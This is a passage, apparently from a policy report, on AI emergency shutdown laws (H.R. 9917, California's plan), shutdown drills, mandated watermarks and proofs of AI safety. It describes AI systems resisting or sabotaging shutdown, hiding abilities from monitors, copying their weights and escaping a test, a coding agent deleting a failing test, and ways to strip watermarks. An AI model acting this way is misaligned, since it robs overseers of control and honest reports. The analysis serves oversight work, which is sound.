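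An order can be issued only after a "covered incident" has occurred. One type is unintended conduct by the system that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million in economic damage. Another is sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut down. In a third, the system conceals its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism. The last is a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

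That last definition has no minimum level of harm. A coding agent that deletes a failing test to make a broken program appear to work arguably meets it. The government's response would have to be proportionate, which should rule out shutting down a major service over a deleted test. But the wording gives officials far more discretion than the figures for deaths and damage suggest.

The bill fits the July incident poorly. Broadband Breakfast points out that a covered incident must happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", red-teaming being a deliberate search for a system's weaknesses, and that the break-in began inside a test. The government could answer that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and Hugging Face's servers were not part of one. The bill also covers only systems that companies offer to others, and OpenAI had not released this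 model. The text on Lieu's website is dated July 13, eight days before OpenAI's disclosure, which may explain the poor fit. SB 1047 would have handled unreleased models better, because its shutdown duty began before training and did not depend on release.

A company that receives an order must preserve the weights and operating records, notify users as far as practicable and confirm that it has complied. It has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force meanwhile. If the secretary does not answer within five days, the request fails. The company can also petition a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order.

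Fines can reach $2 million a day for ordinary violations and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. At the higher rate, a company with $500 million in annual revenue would lose a year's revenue in 25 days. A company with $50 billion would take in enough revenue to cover the daily fine in about three and a half hours, so the government might have to seek a court order against the largest companies, which another provision allows.

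The department would check compliance mainly after an emergency. Once a company confirms that it has carried out an order, the department must verify this by an audit, telemetry (automatic records of what the system is doing), an on-site inspection or another forensic review. The bill does not require anyone to test the switch beforehand. The department could investigate a company or subpoena its records, and it might add tests when it writes the detailed rules. Its published standards for shutting systems down would be voluntary.

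One clause makes this gap more serious. If a technical defect causes a violation and the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it, the violation does not count. This is sensible for faults found in routine tests, because it encourages companies to look for them. But the clause also applies to emergency orders. Read literally, it would let a company whose switch failed in a real emergency avoid a fine by repairing the switch within 30 days.

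By late November 2026 the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended in early January, after which he would have to reintroduce it. His position will be stronger by then, since House Democrats have elected him chair of their caucus and will hold the majority. Another group of House members released an outline of a SAFE AI Act on November 19. According to Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, the act would include targeted emergency authority to stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger".

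### California's second attempt

Newsom took up the off switch again in September 2026, when he issued an executive order asking state officials and outside experts to recommend changes to the law within two months. One idea under consideration was a switch that an independent verification organisation would check for effectiveness "on an ongoing basis", according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (2026). The resulting 85-page report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out in November.

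The report makes testing a much larger part of the duty than the federal bill does. Every large developer would need a plan for shutting down its models in an emergency, and independent evaluators would check it. Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* describes plans, coordinated with cloud providers, to halt training, disable agents and restrict access, with periodic tests of the procedures. Companies would also have to look for ways a shutdown could fail. The podcast host Rob Wiblin lists three in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*: the model might resist, it might copy its weights elsewhere, or outsiders might get into the shutdown controls.

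The developer would be responsible for acting first, and the state could step in if the danger was imminent and the developer could not or would not contain it. Unlike the federal bill, California's plan would let officials act before an incident. They would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. An order would take effect immediately, though the developer could ask a court to suspend it. The state would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, lift the order once the imminent danger had passed, and investigate afterwards. H.R. 9917 also calls for proportionate action but has no rule on when an order must end.

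Compelling evidence is harder to define. Bureau of AI points out that neither California's plan nor the SAFE AI Act outline ties the emergency power to anything measurable. Officials would have to judge under pressure whether a danger was serious enough, probably with information mostly from the company.

None of this is law yet. California's legislature returns on December 7, 2026, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who takes office in January, has said he welcomes parts of the plan, including shutdown authority. According to Wiblin, a law passed in 2027 would not normally take effect until January 2028. Legislators could make it effective immediately with a two-thirds vote. If they passed it by a simple majority in a special session, it would take effect about three months after the session ended. Wiblin expects companies to consider challenging such a law on the grounds that it violates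 free speech, reaches beyond California's borders, or denies them due process when the state orders a shutdown.

### Objections to a mandatory switch

A developer can switch off only the copies it controls. Its switch won't work on copies run from stolen weights, copies that a model has made of itself on another server, or open-weight copies that other people run. According to Al Bayan, California's report acknowledges that models already running on independent servers are hard to disable. Supporters can fairly reply that the most valuable models mostly run on machines that their developers own or rent, so the switch would cover nearly all copies at the start of an emergency, which is a reason to use it early.

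An off switch in the chips themselves would reach further. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed chips that would run only with a valid operating licence. Withdrawing the licence would stop even a stolen copy of an AI system, if it was running on such chips. This kind of switch would not affect the ordinary chips already in use, and it would give whoever issued the licences much more power than California's plan or H.R. 9917 would give the government.

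Shutting down a model could also harm the people who depend on it. If a hospital uses it to decide which scans a radiologist should look at first, a sudden shutdown at night could delay an urgent case. H.R. 9917 directs the department to consider disruption to critical infrastructure, and California's report treats full shutdown as a last resort. A backup helps only if the hospital has tried working with it, and an earlier version of the model helps only if it does not have the same fault. Officials are also likely to hesitate longer before using the switch as more hospitals and banks come to rely on a model.

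Some critics expect the switch to create a new weakness. An opinion article in CyberScoop compares H.R. 9917 to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s American plan for encryption chips whose keys the government could obtain. "You don't secure a system by building a way to break into it," it argues, recommending mandatory red-teaming, stronger security requirements and clear liability instead. The comparison is loose, because H.R. 9917 gives the government no key, and companies can already turn off their own servers. But a control that can stop every copy of a model at once is a tempting target, because an attacker who reached it could take down every service that used the model. California's proposal to test the shutdown controls against outsiders therefore seems sensible.

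Governments might also misuse the power, for example by threatening a company whose chatbot annoyed them or by calling a commercial dispute an emergency. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) objects that it remains dangerously unclear who would use such a switch, what it would turn off, and when its use would be justified. H.R. 9917 is fairly clear on the first two points but not on the third, because it defines losing control so broadly. The order against Anthropic complicates the objection, since it shows that officials can already force a shutdown under a law written for something else. A dedicated law would at least require a specific finding and a report to Congress, and allow a challenge in court. But H.R. 9917 does not withdraw the older export power, so a government could still use that power to avoid these conditions.

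The last objection is that a switch would make people feel safer than they are. Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) treats the idea of a rogue AI changing the passwords on its own servers and locking out its operators as science fiction. The exposed logins in the July incident make the password change seem less far-fetched. In some controlled experiments, AI models have interfered with attempts to shut them down. A switch that works by asking the model to stop therefore depends on the model's willingness to comply, and an off switch is supposed to work without it. The operator needs controls that the model cannot reach, such as separate credentials, a network connection that someone can cut, or the power supply.

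### Timing a shutdown

The most direct way to check an off switch is to use it and time the result. Before the drill, the developer lists every place where the model runs, including its own data centres, rented cloud machines, research clusters and partner companies' servers. The inspector chooses the moment, preferably at night and without warning, and gives the order to whoever is on duty. Meanwhile, test accounts send a request through every route to the model once a second. The shutdown is complete when no route returns a response. The inspector then tests whether the model's credentials still give access to anything. Bureau of AI advises organisations to document how each system can be disabled, who can do it, how long it takes and what else stops working as a result, and to record any failures.

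Suppose the developer's own servers stop after four minutes, but a partner's cloud service continues for 50 because nobody there can find the person with authority to stop it. The shutdown time is then 50 minutes, long enough for an agent that acts every two seconds to take 1,500 actions. H.R. 9917 sets no time limit for a shutdown, so an inspector would have no figure to compare this with. A regulator could turn the drill into a performance standard by requiring every route to stop within, say, ten minutes.

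A full drill interrupts paying customers, so developers would probably prefer to test one data centre or a small share of traffic. That can miss faults that appear only at scale, such as control software that can stop a hundred machines at once but jams at ten thousand. The June order against Anthropic came closer to a full-scale test than most drills will. It showed that a company could withdraw two leading models worldwide, but it gave little evidence about what would happen if a model or an intruder were working against the shutdown.

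Even a perfect record in drills is weaker evidence of reliability than it looks. If a developer passes twelve monthly drills in a row, the true failure rate could still be as high as 22 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1 percent would take about 300 consecutive successful drills. Both figures assume that the drills resemble a real emergency, which may involve an opponent trying to prevent the shutdown.

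In a harder drill, testers could receive the same credentials and tools as the model, with instructions to keep a copy running after the shutdown order. If they succeed, a capable model might too. If they fail, the developer learns only that those testers could not do it in the time they had. The testers may also start from the developer's list of places where the model runs, and a drill does not time the shutdown of a copy missing from that list.

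An ordinary drill is timed from the shutdown order, so it leaves out the delay between the start of an emergency and the order. The models in the July incident were loose for four days, and cutting the shutdown time from 50 minutes to ten would have shortened that by less than 1 percent. To test the longer delay before the order, an inspector could stage an escape with a harmless program without telling the monitoring team, and start timing when the program gets out.

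## Required watermarks, a built-in feature already in law

Laws in China, the European Union and California already require developers to build a feature into their AI systems that marks the output so that software can recognise it as machine-made. No other laws in force come as close to testing the proposals for AGI, but the test is an easy one, because a marking system does the same thing to every output and needs no judgement about harm or legality. By contrast, a model that refuses to help with weapons has to recognise a dangerous request in disguise, and an off switch has to work in an emergency that nobody has rehearsed.

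### What the three laws require

China's rules are the oldest. The central government's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) took effect on September 1, 2025. They require a visible or audible label on output that might mislead the public. They also require a hidden label in the file's metadata, the descriptive information stored alongside its content. The measures encourage but do not require watermarks within the content itself.

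The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Labeling method for content generated by artificial intelligence* (2025), a mandatory national standard numbered GB 45438-2025, requires a label's text on a picture to be at least 5 percent as tall as the picture's shortest side is long. A label must stay on a video for at least two seconds. An audio label can be spoken or can use the rhythm short-long, short-short, which is Morse code for "AI". An inspector could check most of these requirements by measuring the label's size and duration.

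Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act is much less specific. Developers must make their systems' output detectable by machine, using a method that is robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible". The duty has applied to new systems since August 2, 2026. A July amendment gave systems already on the market until December 2, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover. About 190 organisations, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, have signed a voluntary code on how to comply, according to *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026).

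California's AI Transparency Act, SB 942, was due to start in January 2026, but the legislature postponed it to August 2. It applies to companies whose AI systems have more than a million monthly users, and it covers images, video and audio but not text. According to TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative*, the law requires a hidden mark that identifies the company, the system and the time of creation. Where feasible, the mark must also be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove". The company must offer the public a free tool that detects its marks. The fine for each violation is $5,000 a day, or about $1.8 million a year, which a large company could easily afford.

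### How a text watermark works

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it scores every token in its vocabulary and picks one at random, with higher-scoring tokens more likely to be picked. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) describes a way to watermark text by biasing this random choice.

The software combines a secret key with the previous word and uses the result to split the vocabulary at random into a green list and a red list. It then adds a small bonus to the score of every green word before the model picks the next word. If "overcast" and "grey" fit a sentence equally well and only "grey" is green, the model will usually write "grey". The lists change with every word, so "grey" may be red in the next sentence, and a reader won't notice the watermark.

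The detector needs the key but not the model. It recreates the lists for each position in a text and counts the green words. People who write without the key will also use green words, but only about as often as chance predicts. The detector therefore measures how far the count exceeds chance, using a formula that *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026) gives in general form:

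z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1−γ))

Here T is the number of words, G is the number of green ones, and γ is the share of the vocabulary on the green list. Suppose a text has 200 words, half the vocabulary is green, and the detector counts 140 green words. The number expected by chance is 100, so the excess is 40. The bottom of the formula is the standard deviation, the typical size of a chance fluctuation. In this example it is √50, or about 7.1. Dividing 40 by 7.1 gives a z of about 5.7. Someone writing without the key would reach that score less than once in 100 million texts.

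The test is much weaker on short texts. If 14 of 20 words are green, the same share as before, z is only 1.8, and about one in 17 unmarked texts of that length would contain at least that many green words.

Someone also has to choose the score at which the detector counts a text as marked. With a threshold of 4, it would wrongly flag about one human text in 30,000, so a service that checked ten million human texts would wrongly flag about 300 of them. OpenAI raised this concern in 2024, when it explained why it had not released a text watermark it had built. With a higher threshold, the detector would wrongly flag fewer human texts but miss more marked ones.

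The watermark also works only where the model has more than one plausible next token. After "2 + 2 =" there is usually only one sensible next token, so the key can't influence the choice. Computer code has many such places. Nemecek and colleagues tested SynthID-Text, a watermark from Google DeepMind, on two open-weight models and found that detection on code was barely better than guessing.

Google has used SynthID-Text in Gemini since 2024. Anthropic adopted a version of it for Claude in August 2026, as it explains in *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026). SynthID-Text draws several candidate words and scores each using the key and the preceding words. It then picks one through a knockout tournament that favours high scores, rather than using a green list. The detector checks whether the average score in a text is higher than chance would produce.

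### Labels attached to the file

The main alternative is to leave the content unchanged and record its origin in the metadata. Many Western companies use a format from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. The software that creates a picture attaches a note about its origin and signs the note cryptographically, so that anyone can tell if somebody has altered it. China's standard prescribes a short line of text named "AIGC". It contains a 1 if the content is AI-generated, a 2 if it may be, and a 3 if a platform suspects it is, followed by the provider's name and a serial number. The standard makes a signature optional, so a false label is easier to write.

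Metadata is easier to check than a watermark because anyone can read it with a free tool, without a secret key or a statistical threshold. It is also easier to lose, since a screenshot of a picture is a new file without the original's metadata. Text copied from a chat window has no file to hold metadata, so companies that want copied text to stay marked need a watermark.

### How many systems comply

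In *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025) tested 50 widely used image generators before the EU duty began. The study later appeared in a journal as *Missing the Mark*. Most of the generators came from top results in Google Search and Apple's App Store, and ten came from Hugging Face. The researchers made at least two images with each system, one from the prompt "A PhD student" and one deepfake, usually of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. They then read the documentation and any available code, inspected the metadata, and ran the watermark detectors they could obtain.

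Only 19 of the 50 systems used any machine-readable mark, and five of those marked only some of their images. Eight of the ten companies that ran their own models marked their images, compared with 11 of the other 40 systems. Twelve systems relied on metadata, the easier kind of mark to remove. Nine put a visible label on the deepfake, but five of these let users avoid it, for example by paying. The count of 19 could be too low, since a watermark that only the company can detect would have been missed.

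In a newer test, reported in *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) made 17 images and videos with ten popular tools in September 2026. Fifteen of the files carried a machine-readable mark, and the other two, from Luma, had only a visible one. Files from the Chinese service Kling AI and from HappyHorse contained the "AIGC" line that China's standard prescribes. An inspector who used only the C2PA checking tool would have missed that line, because the tool returned an error on those files.

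The rise from 38 percent to 15 files in 17 is weak evidence about whether the laws worked, because the second test was small and covered only well-known tools. Five of them, from OpenAI, Google, Adobe, Runway and xAI, were also in the first study and already marked their images then. The second test left out the obscure apps that did worst in 2025.

Evidence on Chinese services is less systematic. *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* (Oxford China Policy Lab, 2026) reviewed the first ten months of the rules and found that providers label their output, but in ways that suit their business. The rules let a provider leave off the visible label, but not the hidden one, at a user's request if the user accepts responsibility for labelling and the provider keeps records for six months. ByteDance's image and video service Dreamina offers this exemption as a paid feature. Regulators have run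 repeated campaigns against unlabelled content, yet the review reports that unlabelled AI videos were still easy to find on WeChat and Rednote in June 2026.

### What removes a mark

Editing gradually weakens a text watermark. Suppose someone who doesn't know the key replaces 50 scattered words in the 200-word text above. The detector uses the previous word to recreate the lists, so each replacement affects both the new word and the one after it, and about 100 words are then green only by chance. The expected green count falls from 140 to 120 and z from 5.7 to 2.8, below a threshold of 4. A longer text can withstand more editing. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* gives the example of a 1,000-word text made entirely of green words. Even if an attacker changes 200 words in the most damaging way possible, z is still about 6.3.

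Anthropic acknowledges that a full paraphrase removes the watermark. Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026), in *Watermarking*, go further, calling strong text watermarking impossible against an opponent who adapts the attack, and propose auditable compliance instead. There is demand for removal. Within a week of Anthropic announcing the watermark, a program that was supposed to strip it had collected more than 10,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, although nobody had published evidence that it worked.

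For pictures and video, the method of marking matters more. Rijsbosch and colleagues uploaded their 17 files to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, where the platforms accepted them. The platforms labelled only 36 of the 59 uploads as AI-generated. In the posts the researchers could download, the platforms' routine processing had removed most of the metadata, but Google's and OpenAI's own checking tools could still recognise the files they had recognised before.

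Open-weight models are harder to cover. The software that runs a model usually adds the watermark, so anyone who runs the weights on their own machine can skip that step. In the 2025 study, none of the five popular open models tested through Hugging Face's standard interface produced marked images, even though some of their developers marked images elsewhere. California requires a company to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of learning that the customer has disabled the marking. A company would struggle to enforce the revocation against an anonymous person who downloaded the weights.

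### Checking the mark from outside

To check a watermark from the output alone, an inspector could collect 500 long answers through ordinary customer accounts, mix them with 500 passages that people wrote before language models existed, and run them all through the detector in random order. This would show how many marked texts the detector catches and how many human texts it wrongly flags. Confirming a very low false alarm rate takes many more human texts, but old ones are easy to obtain. To show that the rate is below one in 30,000, the inspector would have to run about 90,000 of them without a single false alarm.

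The inspector needs no access to the weights and can repeat the test every month on whatever version customers are using, because every sufficiently long answer should contain the mark. But ordinary answers don't show whether a model has a disposition that matters only in rare situations, such as refusing to help an expert who has disguised a weapons project.

Even a watermark is hard to confirm without its detector. *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (2024) introduced tests that use only prompts and answers. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) tried one of them on Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic says is watermarked. The model is told to copy a sentence ending in a string of digits and then choose one of four words, such as the names of fruits. A watermark should make the model's preferred word depend on the digits. The test worked on a small model that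 Desyatirikov had watermarked himself, but none of the ten versions he tried on Claude detected a watermark.

One possible reason is that SynthID-Text skips the watermark after a string of words that has already appeared. If Claude's version also counts strings in the user's prompt, the copied digits would switch off the watermark at the point the test measures. Desyatirikov redesigned the test so that the model had to compose the digits itself. Fable's choices then shifted strongly with the digits, while those of two unmarked Claude models barely did. But Fable refused 44 percent of the requests, and refused some digits more than others, so the result was inconclusive under the rules he had set in advance. Anthropic later watermarked the other two models, and one of them then showed a shift of the same size. This change suggests a watermark, but an unmarked open-weight model had shown an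 equally large shift.

Outsiders therefore depend on the company for the detector. In early December 2026, Anthropic's detector was in private preview for regulators, researchers, journalists and some other groups, according to *How Claude marks AI-generated content*.

Even a perfect detector would not show whether a watermark can identify users. Many users suspected that Claude's watermark could identify them, and Anthropic replied that it carries no information about a person or organisation. Nemecek and colleagues point out that a company could give each customer a different key and trace a text by finding the key that matches. Outsiders could not tell from the output whether a company was doing this, so an auditor would have to examine how the company assigns its keys.

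## Requiring a mathematical proof of safety

An AI system can pass twelve shutdown drills and still fail in a way that nobody has seen. Some researchers therefore want the law to allow a powerful system only if there is a mathematical proof that it is safe, which would rule out failure in every case as long as the proof's assumptions hold. Such proofs come from formal verification, which engineers have used routinely since about 2000 to check chip designs and some critical software.

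### Putting the burden on the developer

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, compare their plan to drug approval. Just as a company can't sell a new drug in the United States until it has convinced the Food and Drug Administration that the drug is safe, a developer couldn't deploy a potentially harmful AI system until it had proved that the system met standards set by society. Unlike drug approval, the plan would be enforced through hardware, because makers of powerful chips would have to build them not to run any program without a valid proof. The same restriction would apply to stolen and open-weight copies, at least on chips that complied.

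They would extend the idea to other machines through "provable contracts", which are precisely written rules that secure hardware checks before a device acts. A drone, for example, might start its motors only after receiving a proof that its flight plan avoids airports. Someone who breaks an ordinary contract may end up in court, whereas a drone without the proof would be unable to take off. In their main example, a terrorist group uses AI to design a virus, orders the DNA from a laboratory and spreads the virus by drone. The design software, the DNA synthesiser and the drone would each require a proof, so the group would have to get past all three checks.

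In *Affirmative safety*, Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024) propose that regulators set a maximum acceptable probability for each kind of disaster and require developers to show that their systems stay below it. Their illustrative limit for AI-enabled biological weapons is one in 100,000. Designers of nuclear reactors already have to show that they expect core damage less than once in 10,000 years. AI developers could use tests as part of their evidence, but the strictest option, a "safe-by-design" rule, would require formal verification that a powerful system behaves safely within provable limits on its capabilities. Wasil and colleagues found few formal guarantees of any safety property for leading systems.

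The computer scientist Stuart Russell has also argued for proofs, and he co-wrote the fullest technical case for them with sixteen others. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) would require developers above some level of risk or capability to show that their systems are safe, and it argues that tests alone can't show this. It gives the example of ChatGPT, which OpenAI tested for months before release, yet users got around its safeguards within a day. It also points out that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, before engineers had a better theory of structures. But engineers made bridges safer with better estimates and safety margins, so the example supports theory in general more than it supports proof.

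### Proof-carrying code

Checking a proof is much easier than finding one. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone can check the answer, 83 and 97, with one multiplication. George Necula used this difference in his 1998 thesis on proof-carrying code. The developer finds a proof that a program obeys a given rule and attaches it to the program. The recipient then runs a small checker, which tests whether each line of the proof follows from earlier lines by a permitted step. If any line fails, the recipient rejects the program.

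The recipient can check a proof without trusting the developer or the tool that found it. A regulator could accept a proof from an AI system that it suspected of trying to deceive it, but accepting a test report from such a system would be unwise. Tegmark and Omohundro would therefore let AI write the program and the proof, but never the proof checker, and they would keep people in charge of the specification. They note that a checker for Metamath, a formal language for mathematics, takes only 300 lines of code.

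Necula's original applications involved simple properties, such as a program never misusing one type of data as another. A language model is a much harder case. Tegmark and Omohundro think the workings of neural networks are too messy to verify, so they expect that most of the powerful systems allowed to run would not be neural networks. Developers would train a network, use AI to turn what it had learned into ordinary code with a proof attached, and then run that code instead of the network.

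Nobody has converted anything like a leading language model into explicit software. Tegmark and Omohundro concede that one method, in which the system explains its own knowledge as code, may not be possible until AGI exists. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds doubts that explicit software would match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. If he is right, a law requiring the conversion would in practice ban the most capable models.

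### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues let developers keep the neural network but ask them to add a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. Suppose an AI system controls the gates of a dam. The world model describes mathematically how the water level responds to rain and to the gates. The specification might require the chance of the water rising above 40 metres to stay below one in a million per year. The verifier produces a proof, or a reliable upper limit on the probability, showing that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

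They grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked. World models range from level 0, which means having none, through simulators nobody can inspect, to models that experts have fully audited and models derived from the laws of physics. At level 5, the highest, the specification holds in every possible world, so the proof needs no world model. Specifications start with the intuitions of human judges and end at level 7 with a complete account of everything people might want. Most practical examples are around level 3, which covers hand-written rules for limited properties.

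The scale for verifiers has eleven levels. A standard set of test questions, such as the one in China's rules, would reach level 2. Automated searches for failures rank higher. Strong guarantees begin at level 8, where the verifier can calculate what share of possible cases it has not yet covered. Formal proofs reach level 9, and a proof short enough for a person to read reaches level 10.

The verifier can also check individual decisions instead of the whole AI system. At the dam, the AI would propose a gate setting, the verifier would check it against the world model, and a simple backup controller would take over if the check failed. The AI could remain a black box. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) describes a minimal version in which a judging program examines each output and replaces any it rejects with a harmless default.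 The combined system then meets the judge's criteria by construction. The remaining difficulty is writing the judge, which is easy if it has to check a water level but very hard if it has to assess a conversation.

### Proofs about neural networks

A neural network consists of many small calculations, and a verifier can follow a range of inputs through them. Take one unit that computes

y = max(0, 2a − b)

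where a lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and b between 0.1 and 0.3. Doubling a gives a number between 0.8 and 1.2. Subtracting b takes away at least 0.1 and at most 0.3, so the result lies between 0.5 and 1.1. That range is entirely above zero, so the max leaves it unchanged. This proves that y lies between 0.5 and 1.1 for every permitted pair of inputs, although there are infinitely many pairs and no test could try them all.

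The method becomes less precise as calculations build on each other. Suppose the next unit computes z = y − 2a. Since y equals 2a − b, z equals −b, which is always negative here. But a verifier that tracks only ranges ignores the fact that y and 2a rise and fall together. It combines any y from 0.5 to 1.1 with any 2a from 0.8 to 1.2, so it gets a range of −0.7 to 0.3 for z and fails to prove that z is negative.

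One remedy is to split the range of a into five equal pieces and treat each separately. The upper limit for z is then −0.02 in every piece, which completes the proof. But the number of combinations to check grows quickly with the number of inputs. With ten inputs, each split into five pieces, the verifier would have nearly ten million. Another remedy is to carry formulas through the network along with the ranges, and the best tools combine both remedies.

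*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) compares neural network verification tools. Eight teams submitted a tool, and seven finished. Each problem consisted of a network, a property and a time limit, and a whole set of problems could take at most six hours on a single rented machine. A typical property is local robustness, meaning that an image classifier keeps the same answer when every pixel changes by no more than a small amount. A tool earned 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for a wrong one.

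The networks vary greatly in size. ACAS Xu, a long-standing set of problems, uses networks of 300 units that advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Another set uses VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014 with about 138 million weights, which some of the tools attempt to verify. Leading language models are far larger. Hatfield-Dodds says that even a small model with a few billion weights is far beyond what the tools can usefully verify. He adds that a proof that treats a computer's rounded numbers as exact may not apply to the system that actually runs. Kaulen and colleagues still call neural network verification an open problem.

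Faster tools would not be enough to prove that a model meets the refusal requirement, because somebody must first define the set of inputs it should always refuse. Local robustness is easy to state because a small change to a picture is a small change to some numbers. But somebody can ask the same dangerous question in another language, as part of a story, or in ten harmless-looking pieces, and the numbers that enter the model will be very different each time.

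### What no program can decide

Another argument, based on Rice's theorem of 1953, is that a general safety checker is impossible, however fast computers become. According to the theorem, if some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it behaves that way.

The proof uses Alan Turing's result that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it will stop or run forever. If such an algorithm existed, a program could apply the algorithm to itself and then do the opposite of what the algorithm predicted. Now suppose that a safety checker could determine whether any program would ever send a nuclear launch code. Take an arbitrary program T and write a new one that first runs T, in isolation, and then sends the code. The new program sends the code if and only if T stops. The safety checker could therefore determine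 whether T stops, which Turing proved impossible.

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in a journal in 2021) applies this proof to harm. It defines containment as a control strategy that stops a program when it would harm people and otherwise lets it run. It assumes that a superintelligence can run any program a general computer can, on inputs as complex as the state of the world. A perfect control strategy would then have to solve Turing's halting problem, so none can exist.

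But Rice's theorem allows a licensing office to reject any system that arrives without a proof, so the office doesn't need to give the right answer about every program. It will turn away some safe systems, whose developers will lose money, but if the proofs are sound it will admit no system that violates the specification. Melo and colleagues give a constructive version of this reply, which the theorem also allows. Developers can start with components that they have proved safe, combine them only in ways that preserve the property, and build an unlimited number of systems that meet the specification.

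Alfonseca and colleagues say that formal verification works only for very restricted programs, such as train scheduling, and that nobody could restrict a superintelligence that much and still use it against epidemics or poverty. This may be true, but it is a judgement about engineering that the theorem doesn't establish. People can sometimes prove how particular programs behave even when no algorithm can do so for all of them, as one of the paper's own examples shows. It discusses "busy beavers", tiny programs that run as long as possible before stopping, and mentions about 40 five-state machines that nobody had proved would stop or run forever. In 2024 an online collaboration finished the five-state case with a computer-checked proof.

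The safety of a language model with fixed weights and a fixed maximum input is decidable in principle, because someone could try every input. Doing so would take far too much computation, since a prompt of 1,000 characters at eight bits each has about 10^2408 possibilities. Melo and colleagues warn that decidability is no longer guaranteed when a developer runs the model in a loop, as an agent, because the loop may never end. They recommend a hard limit on the number of steps.

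Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, accepts that someone may verify one fixed system at one moment, but proves that no algorithm can tell, in general, whether a safety property will survive when a system rewrites itself. The licensing office can still demand a new proof before each rewritten version runs. This would slow down a system that improves itself every hour, and it would fail if the system could run a new version where nobody checks proofs.

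Some impossibility results depend heavily on their definitions. *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) shows that safety, trust and AGI are incompatible, but it defines a safe system as one that never makes a false claim. A regulator worried about pathogens could tolerate a model that sometimes gets a date wrong.

Tegmark and Omohundro overstate what a missing proof implies. They argue that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and that a sufficiently powerful AI may well find it. For a finite computer, every true property does have a proof, even if the proof only checks every case, but it may be too long for anyone to write down. So if a developer can't produce a proof, the system may be unsafe, or it may be safe without anyone being able to prove it.

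### Who checks the checker

A proof is only as trustworthy as the program that checks it, and that program needs checking too. Yampolskiy (2016), in *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability*, describes an infinite regress in which each verifier needs another, so more checking increases confidence without ever reaching certainty. The last verifier is usually a person, whose reasoning nobody can verify. Gumbau Mezquita finds a similar regress when one AGI supervises another, because any supervisor able to audit an AGI must be an AGI too.

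Proof-carrying code avoids the second regress. The checker doesn't have to understand the system or match its intelligence, since it only checks each line of a proof against a short list of rules. The first regress remains, but it can be short. Hundreds of people can read a 300-line checker, and a regulator can commission several checkers from separate teams. If two checkers each accepted one flawed proof in 10,000, and their errors were independent, both would accept only one in 100 million. Shared mistakes and faulty chips would make the real figure worse, but an uncertainty of that size is still tiny compared with the others in a safety decision.

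Yampolskiy also quotes the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who warned users about a program: "I have only proved it correct, not tried it." Knuth's warning applies even if the checker is perfect, because a program can meet its specification and still fail in use.

### The gap between the model and the world

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world. Engineers used formal verification on the software of the lander that put NASA's Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. This guaranteed that the software was free of certain internal faults, but not that the lander would land. Mars missions have failed about half the time, and by one analysis software accounts for about a fifth of the risk, so perfect software would have cut the failure rate only from about 50 percent to about 40 percent.

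Biology is much harder to model than a landing. Tegmark and Omohundro want biochemical design software to produce only designs that are provably safe for people. Dickson says that proving this about a new virus would require simulating its effects on a whole human body over years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also need accurate data about the body's initial state, which nobody can collect. Hatfield-Dodds says that meeting the requirement would take a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

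A critical comment under Dickson's essay argues that the sensible version of the proposal is narrower. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. DNA orders and lists of forbidden sequences are both made of strings of letters, so a manufacturer could prove, without simulating the body, that its software never accepts an order that matches the list. But the proof would not cover a dangerous virus that is missing from the list.

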